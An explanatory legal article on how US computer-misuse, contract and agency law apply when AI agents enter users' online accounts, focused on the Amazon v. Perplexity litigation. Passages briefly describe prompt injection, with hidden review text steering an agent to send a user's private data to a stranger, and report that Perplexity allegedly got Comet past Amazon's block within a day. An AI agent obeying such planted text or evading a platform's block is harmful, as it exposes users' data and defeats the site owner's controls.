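# Legal authorization when AI agents access online accounts on a user's behalf

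## How an AI agent enters an account, and which laws apply

An AI agent is software that carries out a task on its own after a person tells it what to do, using websites or the programming interfaces that companies offer to other software. Since 2025, companies including Perplexity, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta have released agents that can work inside people's existing accounts. *The new era of browsing* lists shopping, checking whether bills are paid and managing subscriptions among the uses of Google's agent.

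The legal difficulty is that an online account sits on a company's computer, and the company may not want an AI agent there even if the account holder does. The United States has no single statute on this. Courts have only begun to apply several older statutes, which were written with hackers, customers and bank clerks in mind. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, issued the first federal appellate ruling in August 2026. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) limited the holding to the meaning of "access" on the facts of one product.

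### The parties and a running example

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle from an online shop and then pay an electricity bill from a bank account. The shop's terms of service, the contract a customer accepts when opening an account, forbid agents.

The user is the person who holds the accounts and gives the instruction. The provider is the company that makes and runs the agent. The shop and the bank are both platforms, companies whose computers store the accounts, but different laws govern them. There may also be an outside attacker. An attacker might hide text in a review on the kettle page that tells the agent to send the user's private details elsewhere, hoping the agent will mistake the text for an instruction. This is called prompt injection, and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns users that its safeguards do not fully protect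 against such risks.

The shop in the example resembles a real case. In September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, a personal agent from Meta. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who sent Muse shopping saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use".

### Credentials, sessions and tokens

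Credentials, such as a password, one-time code or key, prove a person's right to enter an account. After login, the platform's server sends the browser a cookie, a string of characters that it associates with that user. The browser returns the cookie with each later request, so the user doesn't have to enter credentials on every page. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026) describes this as standard practice, which most major browsers follow. The session is the period in which the cookie works and the platform treats requests as the user's own.

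Anyone who has the cookie can therefore use the account while the cookie is valid. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, points out that they need neither the password nor the second factor, such as a code sent to a phone.

A token gives software narrower access than a password does. The platform issues the token at the user's request, limits what the software can do with it, and can cancel it without changing the user's password.

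| Arrangement | Computer that contacts the platform | What opens the account, and where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Local agent | The user's own device | The user's session and saved passwords, on that device |
| Cloud agent | The provider's computer | A session, and in some products the password too, on the provider's computer |
| Token access | Usually the provider's computer | A limited token, with the agent's software |

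### A local agent in the user's open session

Perplexity's Comet is the best-documented local agent because the company had to explain it to a court. Comet consists of an ordinary web browser on the user's device, an "Assistant" inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. If the user has already logged in to the shop, Comet carries out the errand as follows.

1. The browser asks the shop's server for a page and sends the session cookie with the request. The shop returns the page it would show the user.
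2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's device to Perplexity's servers.
3. The AI systems there work out the next step, such as typing "kettle" into the search box, and send the instruction back.
4. The Assistant carries out the step in the browser, which sends the shop a new request, and the cycle repeats.

Only the user's device contacts the shop, and the password stays on the device. This description comes from a brief that McSherry and colleagues filed in support of Perplexity, but the Ninth Circuit quoted it as the clearest one and found that the parties' own descriptions agreed with it. The device does send the content of the screen to the provider. The trial judge thought this important because a screenshot of a logged-in page can include private account information.

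"Local" describes where the browser runs, but the AI model usually runs elsewhere. For example, 9to5Google (2026) reports that Google's agent in Chrome acts on the user's device under the direction of a model in the cloud.

A local agent can reach any site the user's browser can. Google tells users that, for its agent, this includes sites where they have already signed in. If a bank requires a new login before showing the account, providers rely on password managers, which store passwords and fill them in. Google's password manager fills in the login with the user's permission and does not share the password with the agent. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes a similar link to 1Password, in which the user approves each login with biometrics. Users can also keep the agent out of their existing sessions. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a logged-out mode in which the agent ignores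 existing cookies and enters no account without specific approval.

Some providers restrict their agents from completing purchases. Google's agent may hand the task back to the user to complete a financial transaction. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* bars purchases and financial transactions even if the user permits them, so that agent could compare kettles, but the user would have to buy one and pay the electricity bill. Whether the user or the agent completed a purchase will matter if it goes wrong.

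### A cloud agent with a session or stored credentials

A cloud agent works in a browser on the provider's computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a version in which the agent opens the shop's site and pauses at the login page. The user types the username and password into a secure form and completes any second-factor check. The credentials go directly to the remote browser and not to the AI model, and ChatGPT does not keep them. The agent then shops in the logged-in session and asks for confirmation before it pays.

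After login, the session stays on the remote computer until it expires or the user clears it. The agent can return the next day to buy a toaster without asking for the password, and it can work while the user's phone and laptop are off. A promise not to store passwords is useful, but it protects users less than they might suppose, because the session cookie also gives the agent access to the account while it remains valid.

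Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that each user's agent runs on a dedicated cloud machine, which stores the data and credentials for every service the user connects. Muse can use the passwords without seeing them, and a separate program on the machine must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. For purchases, a payment service can generate a single-use card number, so the shop never receives the user's real card details.

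Amazon objects that Muse appears to capture and store its customers' credentials, and Constantin contrasts this with Meta's statement that Muse has no visibility into passwords. The two statements are compatible, because Meta's is only about what the agent can see, and the same announcement confirms that the credentials are stored on Meta's cloud machine. Meta has also announced a version that encrypts the whole machine with a key that only the user holds. If that works as described, the provider will store credentials that it cannot read, which will make it hard to say who holds the password.

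For computer-misuse law, the clearer difference is that the provider's machine now contacts the shop directly. Comet's case in the Ninth Circuit did not involve that situation, and the court expressly left open whether a provider with more control over its agent might gain entry to a platform's servers.

One product can use several arrangements, so its name doesn't show which is in use. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* distinguishes a browser inside the app, an extension that works in the user's existing Chrome session, and the cloud browser. Google's Gemini Spark can switch arrangements during a task. If it is using the browser on the user's laptop and the user shuts the lid, it may carry on in a remote browser on Google's computers without anyone having decided on the switch. There it stops at any login page until the user takes over.

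### Token access

Token access lets an agent enter an account without the user's password. The usual method is OAuth, an internet standard that lets outside software obtain "limited access" to a service after the user approves it with that service (Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*). Model Context Protocol (2026), a specification for connecting AI applications to outside services, adopts the newer version of OAuth for agents.

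If the bank in the electricity bill example offers such a connection, the agent's software sends the user to an authorization server, which the bank may run itself or leave to another company. The user logs in there and approves a defined permission, such as reading the balance and paying one named company. The server then issues a token, which the agent's software sends with every request, and the bank's systems check each time that the token covers the requested action. The Agentic AI Foundation compares the authorization server to a passport office and the server that receives the token to a bouncer, who applies the house's own rules to anyone with a passport.

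The agent never has the password, and a thief who stole the token would get only the access it allows. However, the platform has to build the connection and choose to offer it. A shop that forbids agents will not issue them tokens, so the method that best avoids a legal dispute is unavailable in the cases where one arises.

### Four bodies of law

Computer-misuse law covers entering a computer without permission. Contract law governs what the parties promised each other, both in the platform's terms, which in the example forbid the agent, and in the provider's terms with the user. Banking and payment law determines whether a bank must deal with a third party that its customer sends, and who bears the loss when money leaves the account without the customer's authority. Agency law determines when one person's acts bind another, and tort law determines who must compensate someone who suffers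 harm. Agency law uses "agent" in an older sense, to mean a person who acts for someone else, and whether software can fill that role is a question for courts.

Each body of law can treat the same event differently. If the agent buys four kettles instead of one, the number matters little under computer-misuse law, but agency law determines whether the user owes the shop for all four. As between user and provider, Google's help page puts responsibility on the user, including for unexpected purchases: "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task".

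Computer-misuse law has so far produced the most litigation over agents, and its main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Congress passed the original in 1984 to protect government computers and those holding financial or national-security data, and in 1996 extended it to any "protected computer". That term now covers any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, including the shop's and the bank's servers. The relevant provision, 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2), punishes anyone who gets information from a protected computer by deliberately entering it "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". A person exceeds authorized access by entering with permission and then obtaining or altering information they have no right to obtain or alter.

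The CFAA is a criminal statute that also lets victims sue for damages and court orders. In a civil claim under section 1030(a)(2), as Judge Smith set out the test, the plaintiff has five things to prove:

1. The defendant accessed a computer, and meant to.
2. The defendant had no authorization, or went beyond what the authorization allowed.
3. The defendant got information by doing so.
4. The information came from a protected computer.
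5. The resulting loss came to at least $5,000 within a year, counting everyone affected ("loss" has a statutory definition of its own, which litigants dispute).

A plaintiff who fails on any one of these loses the claim. The same provision also governs criminal prosecutions. A first offense carries up to one year in prison, or up to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain.

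California's counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), defines access more broadly, to include instructing or communicating with a computer. The law also covers anyone who knowingly and without permission causes access or helps provide a means of unlawful access. Under the California Legislature's *Computer crimes* (2015), an owner who suffers damage or loss can sue without meeting a $5,000 minimum, and the court may award attorney's fees.

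### The user's permission and the platform's permission

Both statutes depend on permission, and in the kettle example two parties could give it. The user has agreed to let the agent into the account, but the shop, which owns the computer that hosts the account, has refused. Neither decision determines the other, and providers' documents reflect this. OpenAI, for example, asks the user to approve each new website by default, but warns that each website ultimately decides whether to allow the agent's traffic.

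The trial judge in Amazon v. Perplexity granted Amazon an injunction in March 2026, citing strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, a law firm's note from before the appeal ruling, traces that reasoning to a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision, which held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users willingly shared their credentials. California's model jury instruction, reproduced in Justia's *Comprehensive Computer Data and Access Fraud Act* (2020), similarly refers to the plaintiff's permission where lack of permission is an element of the claim. When the platform sues, the user's consent therefore does not by itself supply that permission.

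The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside without deciding whose permission counts. It found that Amazon would probably fail at the earlier step of showing that Perplexity accessed its computers, because the user accessed them, with Comet's Assistant as a tool. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left this ruling in place in September 2026. The court added that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service with customers.

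## Access: who enters the computer when an agent does the clicking

The Ninth Circuit avoided the question of permission in Amazon v. Perplexity by finding that Perplexity had probably never entered Amazon's computers. That finding depends on how data travels among three sets of computers, and Amazon has since accused Perplexity of misleading the court.

### From private warnings to a lawsuit

Amazon's objections predate Comet. Its cease-and-desist letter of October 31, 2025 describes an earlier episode in which customers bought goods through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed (Amazon, 2025). According to the letter, Perplexity then agreed to stop deploying agents in the store until the two companies settled terms. Comet's agent instead operated in users' own accounts. Amazon says that Perplexity gave no notice of the change, and that Amazon identified the activity itself around the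 start of August 2025.

PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes what Amazon alleges happened next. Amazon told Perplexity that agents had to act openly in the store and that Comet had no permission to be there. A Perplexity executive replied, falsely in Amazon's view, that Comet was not "agentic". Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, and within a day Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon raised the matter with Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on September 12 and 29.

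Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4 in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, under both the CFAA and the CDAFA. *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud Abuse Act* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reproduces the opening of the complaint, in which Amazon compared Perplexity to any other intruder and wrote that its "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick".

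Perplexity gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. Its technical answer, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported, was that credentials stay on the user's device and never reach its servers. In a post that Customer Experience Dive quotes, it also argued from principle, accusing Amazon of denying people the right "to have an assistant or an employee" act for them. That argument treats the agent as a person who acts for the user, but Perplexity later won its appeal as the maker of a browser, which is a tool the user operates.

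### The injunction and the stay

Along with its complaint, Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains the other side during the case. To get one, a plaintiff must show that it will probably win and will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest.

Judge Maxine Chesney heard Amazon's request in March 2026, tentatively ruled for Amazon, and issued a short written order on March 9 that found for Amazon on all four points. She followed Power Ventures, the 2016 Ninth Circuit decision that lets a platform revoke a third party's access. Jones Day notes that no court had applied that framework to AI agents before. She gave much less attention to whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. Kieran McCarthy called the decision "a shockingly poor effort" to grapple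 with agents, and repeated that judgment in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

The ban never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused the order in the week it was due to start. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) identifies the judges who granted the stay as Eric Miller and Patrick Bumatay. Neither sat on the panel that later decided the appeal.

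Perplexity's central warning in its opening brief was that the injunction would let platforms use a criminal statute to shut out competing technology that their own users had chosen to install (PPC Land, *Perplexity fights back*, 2026). Amazon answered that Comet was "a textbook violation" of federal and state law (Konnath, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed in support of Perplexity, while News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade body for publishers, supported Amazon.

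The oral argument on June 11 gave little hint of the result. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity's Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) reports that the panel was skeptical of Perplexity's comparison between prompting Comet and searching in Safari or Chrome, and had trouble with both sides' arguments. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Tung said.

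### How the Ninth Circuit reasoned

Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion of August 4 for a panel that also included Tung and John Hinderaker, a trial judge from Arizona. An appeals court does not decide afresh whether to grant a preliminary injunction. It asks whether the trial judge chose the right legal rule and then applied it in a way that was logical, plausible and supported by the record. Smith found the mistake in Chesney's analysis of access. His argument goes like this:

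1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and "whoever" means a person.
2. Comet's Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the Assistant cannot be the one who accesses.
3. To access a computer is to enter it, or to enter a part of it such as a folder or database. The Supreme Court gave the word this meaning in Van Buren v. United States (2021).
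4. Amazon's computers exchange data with the user's browser, and Perplexity's servers do not contact them.
5. The user, who sets the Assistant its task, is therefore the person who enters Amazon's computers, and Perplexity is not.

Earlier cases gave the panel limited help. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains how Smith dealt with the two closest cases. In Power Ventures, the Ninth Circuit focused on authorization and assumed access without much analysis. In Meta v. BrandTotal (2022), a trial judge found that a browser extension did not access Meta's servers when it collected data Meta had already sent to the user. Smith acknowledged that the Assistant does more than collect data passively, but found the cases similar because neither company's own servers communicated with the platform.

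Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The rule matters in a civil suit like Amazon's because the same words define both the civil violation and the crime. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the panel thought that holding Perplexity liable would require a novel reading of the statute, far from its purpose of preventing hacking. The panel also thought this reading would expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access, which Congress was unlikely to have intended.

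Smith relied on both the CFAA's plain language and lenity, which applies only where a statute is ambiguous. The two are compatible if they answer different questions. The plain language rules out the Assistant as the one who accesses, but it does not settle whether the user or Perplexity does, and lenity helps decide that. Despite the concern for users, the court put the user in the position the statute describes by naming the user as the person who enters, so the user is safe only if authorized.

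Amazon's claim under California's CDAFA failed for the same reason, although that statute also covers a person who causes access. Smith replied that the question was still which person accessed the computer or caused the access, and that this person was the user. This is the weakest part of the opinion, because an event can have two causes, and Perplexity's server helps cause the click when it sends the instruction to click "add to basket". The better defense of the result is that causing access is unlawful only if it happens without permission, but that depends on authorization, which the panel did not decide.

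**The balance of harms.** Amazon argued that the Assistant gave customers a worse shopping experience. Smith found this more abstract than the goodwill a shop loses when customers receive the wrong product, and he thought customers who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame it for a bad experience. Amazon's evidence of security risk was limited. The remaining factors mostly followed from the merits, since an order against conduct that is probably lawful does little for the public. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026), Smith added that the injunction "would impair consumer choice". Another platform could make a stronger case on harm with better evidence, such as records of wrong orders or of accounts taken over through an agent.

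### What the court left open

The panel vacated the injunction and sent the case back to the trial court. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote. Several matters therefore remain undecided:

- **Control.** Smith did not say how much control over an agent, if any, would amount to entry by the provider.
- **Authorization, information and loss.** Amazon has to prove all of these, and the panel stopped before reaching them. Law Disrupted, a podcast by John Quinn, whose firm represents Perplexity, mentions that the company had also argued that it obtained no information from Amazon and caused no damage the statute recognizes.
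- **Tort.** Perplexity may still be liable for what the Assistant does under other law. Ropes & Gray mentions trespass to chattels, which is wrongful interference with someone's property and which platforms have used to protect their servers.
- **Contract.** The ruling leaves Amazon's terms of service with users intact.

Some coverage overstated the ruling. The summary line above *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes retailers as now facing agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar", but the panel considered only two statutes and one product, at a preliminary stage.

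### "A tool, not a person"

The phrase has become the best-known part of the opinion, but it doesn't settle who accessed Amazon. To interpret "whoever", Smith cited a definition in another part of the federal criminal code that expressly includes corporations and companies, so Perplexity is a "whoever" just as much as its users are. A company also accesses a website when its scraping software visits it, even though the software is not a person. Calling the Assistant a tool therefore leaves open who is using it. ZwillGen, another law firm, rightly separates the finding that the Assistant is not a person from the finding that decided the case, which was that the user accesses Amazon and Perplexity does not.

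The panel also treated the question as a choice between the user and Perplexity, but the word "whoever" doesn't require a single answer. A user and a provider might both enter a computer through one piece of software, just as two people can enter a building together. The panel excluded Perplexity because of the network traffic and the user's role in directing the Assistant, so its reasoning may not hold for a product in which either is different.

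Perplexity's comparison with hired help shows how much depends on the agent being software. Suppose the user had given the shop password to a human assistant, who logged in from their own computer to buy the kettle. The assistant would clearly have accessed the shop's computer, and a court would turn directly to whether they had authorization. When software on the user's laptop did the same errand, the panel saw no third person entering the shop's computer. That is a defensible reading of a statute about persons, but it means the law treats the same purchase differently depending on who or what makes it.

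The CFAA also requires that access be intentional, which raises a further difficulty. "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Hinderaker asked at the argument. If it doesn't, a court has to find intent in a person. A user who asks for a kettle certainly intends the agent to visit the shop. But suppose the agent also opens the user's order history, which the user never thought about, to see which kettle wore out. One could say that the user intended whatever the errand reasonably required, but the panel had no reason to say so. Shumaker expects the same problem under any statute whose liability depends on what a person "knows," "intends" or "causes".

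Smith's wording may also have a time limit. He described the Assistant as a tool however advanced it "currently" is.

### Screenshots out, instructions back

The record strongly supported the finding about network traffic. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* reports that Amazon's expert conceded in the trial court that there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com". According to Perplexity's brief, the Assistant sends encrypted screenshots or copies of the page's code, and Perplexity deletes the screenshots within 30 days.

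The screenshots do little to show that Perplexity accessed Amazon's computer, because Amazon has already delivered the page to its customer by the time the Assistant takes one. Sending a copy to Perplexity is like photographing the screen and emailing the picture to a friend, who sees the account page without entering Amazon's computer. BrandTotal applies best to these copies. They could help meet another CFAA requirement, that the defendant obtained information, since a picture of a logged-in account page is information. But the statute requires the defendant to obtain it through the access, so without access the screenshots do not complete the claim. They may matter more under privacy law.

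The instructions sent back to the user's browser are harder to dismiss, because they determine what it clicks. Perplexity argued in its reply brief, as summarized in MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026), that it does not intentionally access Amazon merely by building a browser or responding automatically to users' prompts. Automation alone is a weak defense, because a company that programs a scraper to visit a site intends the visits. Perplexity's better argument is that the user chose both Amazon and the task.

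The ruling has to depend on the user directing the work as well as on which machine sends the requests. Some malware lets a criminal send commands to a victim's computer, whose browser then opens the victim's bank account and moves money. The bank's computers receive requests only from the customer's own device, never from the criminal's server. If access depended only on which machine sends the requests, the criminal would not have accessed the bank's computers, and hardly anyone would accept that result.

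That requirement matters for prompt injection. If text hidden in a product review makes the agent open the user's address book and send it to a stranger, the requests still come from the user's browser, but the user didn't ask for them. The panel's reason for treating the user as the person who enters is then much weaker, and the attacker looks more like the person using the tool.

### Who pressed the button?

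Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, compares the ruling with two older cases in comments at the end of McCarthy's post. In the Cablevision case, a company offered customers a remote video recording service, and the court held that the customers made the copies of the programs because they pressed the button. In Ticketmaster v. RMG (2007), RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to grab scarce concert tickets. As Goldman understands it, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG kept helping, for example by relaying purchase requests through internet addresses associated with RMG so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories.

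Cablevision helps Perplexity, and it would help a cloud provider even more, because the recorder in that case was a remote service and the court still looked to the person giving the command. But a video recorder copies the program the customer selects, while an agent told to find a good kettle picks the search terms, the pages and perhaps the kettle. As the provider's system makes more of the choices, the user's instruction becomes less like pressing a button.

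Goldman asks whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would have left Ticketmaster with claims only against the brokers, or whether the RMG ruling suggests that Amazon should beat Perplexity on other legal theories. The two cases can be reconciled on access because RMG relayed the purchase requests, whereas on the record before the panel Perplexity relayed nothing to Amazon. Goldman thinks the Ninth Circuit's opinion invites courts to examine closely what each provider does for its users, and that a provider becomes the legally relevant actor when it crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line". He expects inconsistent results and high defense costs. That seems right for the next few years, because courts will need separate evidence about each new product's servers, prompts and logins.

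### The rehearing petition and the amended complaint

Amazon petitioned for rehearing on August 18 and, according to FindLaw, asked for it en banc, meaning before a larger group of the court's judges. MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes Amazon as complaining that website owners were losing the ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents". Amazon also argued that the panel should have deferred to the trial court's findings of fact. This was not its strongest argument, because the two sides broadly agreed about how Comet's traffic moved and disagreed about whether that traffic amounted to "access", which is a question of law. The court denied the petition on September 10.

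Eleven days later, on September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. According to Constantin, the central accusation is that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. Constantin adds that the complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law, as does Amazon's block on Meta's Muse, which began the evening before the filing.

The accusation matters because the panel's reasoning relied heavily on its account of Perplexity's servers. If Amazon could prove that those servers contact the store directly, the ruling's description of the product would no longer be accurate, and Amazon could argue its CFAA theory again without facing the panel's main objection. The panel had only predicted the outcome from an early record, so the trial court is free to find different facts.

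Amazon would still have to explain its expert's concession that no such requests existed. It would also have to show what any direct connections were for, since a server that fetches a public product page does something different from one that opens a customer's account. Finally, it would have to prove that the access was unauthorized and caused loss.

As of early December 2026, the press does not appear to have reported a ruling on the amended complaint, and there is no sign of a petition to the Supreme Court. Amazon has until December 9 to file one under the Court's usual 90-day limit, unless it obtains an extension.

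### Local agents, cloud agents and tokens

The ruling fits local agents best. A provider whose agent works in the browser on the user's own device, in a session the user opened, can point to the same technical setup as Comet's. Providers outside the western states have less protection, because the decision binds only the federal courts of the Ninth Circuit. PPC Land reports that Comet's Assistant cannot log in to an Amazon account on its own. A local agent that could do so, or that started tasks nobody had requested, would give a platform grounds to argue that the provider had more control.

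Ropes & Gray advises developers that designs that keep the user's device as the point of contact are less likely to raise CFAA problems. But a local agent can reach every site where the user is logged in, so the design with the least legal risk is not necessarily the safest for the account.

A cloud agent's provider can't rely on the panel's finding that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon, because its own servers do contact the site. RMG's relayed ticket purchases also become a troubling precedent for it. The provider could still argue from Cablevision that the remote machine is only the user's tool, since the user chose the shop, typed the password into the remote browser and ordered the kettle. A court could accept that, particularly where each user has a dedicated machine, as with Muse, and more readily still if only the user holds the key to it. On balance, though, a cloud provider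 is more exposed than Perplexity was, because a company whose own computer opens the account page will find it hard to deny that it entered, even if the user entered too.

Some products, such as Google's Gemini Spark, can move between the two positions during a task. The person who accesses the shop's computer could then change halfway through buying a kettle, even though the user, the instruction and the account stay the same. That is an odd result for a criminal statute, and it's a reason to doubt that courts will decide these cases by the browser's location for long.

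When software uses a token, the provider's server usually contacts the platform directly, so the provider would struggle to deny accessing it. The provider rarely needs to, because the platform agreed to let the software in when it issued the token. A dispute would concern software that exceeded the token's limits or kept trying to get in after the platform cancelled the token.

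## Authorization: whether the user's permission is enough

Authorization is the permission that makes it lawful to access a computer. Congress did not define the word in the CFAA, so courts give it its ordinary meaning. In *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka* (2009), the Ninth Circuit used a dictionary definition, "permission or power granted by an authority". That definition is little help when a user sends an AI agent into a shop account and the shop objects, because either the user or the shop could be the authority.

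Courts and scholars are divided between two rules on whether the user's permission is enough. Under the user-permission rule, anyone who enters an account on the user's behalf shares the user's right to access it, even if the platform objects. Under the two-permission rule, they also need the platform's permission and must stop accessing the account once the platform withdraws it.

The Ninth Circuit did not have to decide in August 2026 whether the user's permission is enough, because it decided the appeal on the issue of access. But the question will still arise for any provider that a court finds did access an account, most likely the provider of a cloud agent.

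The trial judge had applied the two-permission rule, following Power Ventures, which is still precedent. Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that a court now considers that precedent only after the plaintiff proves that the provider was the one who entered.

### A disloyal employee and a borrowed password

The Ninth Circuit developed its view of authorization in employment disputes. Christopher Brekka ran internet marketing for LVRC Holdings, which operated an addiction treatment center in Nevada. While negotiating to buy a share of the company, he emailed its documents, including patients' names, to himself and his wife. The talks failed and he left. LVRC sued under the CFAA, arguing that Brekka had lost his authorization when he started acting for himself.

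The court disagreed, holding that an employee's authorization depends on what the employer has decided and that disloyalty does not end it. A person acts without authorization if they never had permission to use the computer, or if the employer has withdrawn permission and they use it anyway. LVRC also accused Brekka of logging in to a website after he left. The court accepted that this would have been unauthorized, but LVRC could not prove that Brekka had logged in.

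Brekka used his own login, so the court had no reason to consider someone who logs in with an account holder's permission. That situation arose in the prosecution of David Nosal, a director at the recruitment firm Korn/Ferry who left to start a competitor. The firm cancelled his login in December 2004, and cancelled the logins of two colleagues when they left to join him. His former assistant stayed at the firm at his request. On three occasions in 2005, the two colleagues used her password to search the firm's confidential database of more than a million executives.

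A jury convicted Nosal, and in *United States v. Nosal* (2016) a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction. Judge Margaret McKeown wrote that the assistant had "no mantle or authority to override" the firm's decision to shut out its former employees. She added that the ruling would not apply to families who share passwords, partly because the charge required an intent to defraud.

A relative who borrows a password with no dishonest purpose has a defense under the provision used against Nosal. That defense does not carry over to AI agents. Amazon's claim against Perplexity relies on a neighboring provision, section 1030(a)(2), which lacks the defense because it requires only that the access be intentional.

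Reinhardt dissented in *United States v. Nosal* because he thought the majority made criminals of the millions of people who share passwords. He proposed that permission from "either a legitimate account holder or the system owner" should be enough, in a passage quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). This is the broadest form of the user-permission rule. It would protect password borrowers whatever their purpose, including, as McKeown objected, a competitor with a friend inside the company.

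### Facebook's letter to Power Ventures

In the same month in 2016, another Ninth Circuit panel decided the case most relevant to agents, because the account holders were ordinary consumers. The case concerned Power Ventures, which ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks onto one page. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first 100 people who each brought in 100 new friends. When a user clicked a button marked "Yes, I do!", Power used their Facebook account to create an event, photo or status promoting the offer, and Facebook's system sent messages to the user's friends. The promotion generated more than 60,000 emails.

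Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter on December 1 and then blocked its internet address. Power switched addresses and kept accessing Facebook. Its emails showed that its executives knew Facebook had forbidden this.

In *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually known as Power Ventures, Judge Susan Graber wrote that Power had not broken the CFAA before it received Facebook's cease-and-desist letter, because it could reasonably have thought that the users' consent was permission to enter Facebook's computers. After the letter, Power needed authorization from both the users and Facebook, so the court told the trial judge to count damages only from that point. The court also held Power's chief executive personally liable because he had directed the promotional campaign.

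Graber explained the result with an analogy in which someone lends a friend the key to a safe deposit box so that the friend can borrow some jewelry. The friend brings a shotgun to the bank, and the bank throws him out and bans him. Having the key doesn't entitle him to return, because he needs permission from both the box holder and the bank.

Graber limited the ruling in her footnotes. Breaking a website's terms of service is not enough for liability, and neither is getting around an IP address block, because a blocked visitor may not know why the connection failed. She relied on the fact that Facebook had written to Power directly and Power had understood the message. She did not decide the harder case of terms of service that withdraw permission automatically when a customer breaks them. A shop could easily write such a clause about AI agents.

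The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, urged the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the Court declined, and Power Ventures remains binding in the western states.

### Forbidden methods, forbidden purposes and a sick colleague

Later decisions have narrowed computer-misuse law without overruling Power Ventures. In Oracle v. Rimini Street (2018), Rimini provided support to companies that licensed Oracle's software, and used automated tools to download Oracle's support files for them. Oracle's terms allowed the downloads but prohibited that method. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate California's CDAFA. As Wu reads the decision, Rimini's right to take the files came from its customers.

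Rimini is the closest appellate precedent for a shopping agent, because the shop allows the customer to browse and buy and objects only to the software that does it. However, the Ninth Circuit distinguished Power Ventures because Rimini had permission to take the files. A shop would reply that its letter to the agent's provider withdrew that permission. Rimini therefore helps a provider most before it receives such a letter, although it needs more help afterward.

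In Van Buren v. United States (2021), a Georgia police sergeant searched a license-plate database in return for money. His department allowed him to use the database only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access. It described the test as "gates-up-or-down," meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a part of it. If the person can enter, doing so for an improper reason does not make the access unauthorized.

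In a footnote in Van Buren, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether limits in contracts and policies do too. If a shop writes to an agent's provider telling it to stay out, the shop will say that it has lowered the gate for that provider. The provider will answer that the user's password still works, so the gate is up. Van Buren supports the provider's side more than the shop's, but it involved an insider using his own login, and nobody had told him to stay out.

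The most recent appellate decision on shared passwords is NRA Group v. Durenleau (2025), from the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Nicole Durenleau, who worked for a debt collector, was at home with COVID-19 when she gave a colleague her login and asked for a spreadsheet of company passwords. The colleague found it on Durenleau's computer and emailed it to her. This broke company policy, and the company sued them both. The court ruled for the employees, holding that, without evidence of hacking through code, the CFAA does not cover current employees who break workplace computer rules. Wu quotes one of its reasons, that "there are many other causes of action", such as breach of contract and fraud.

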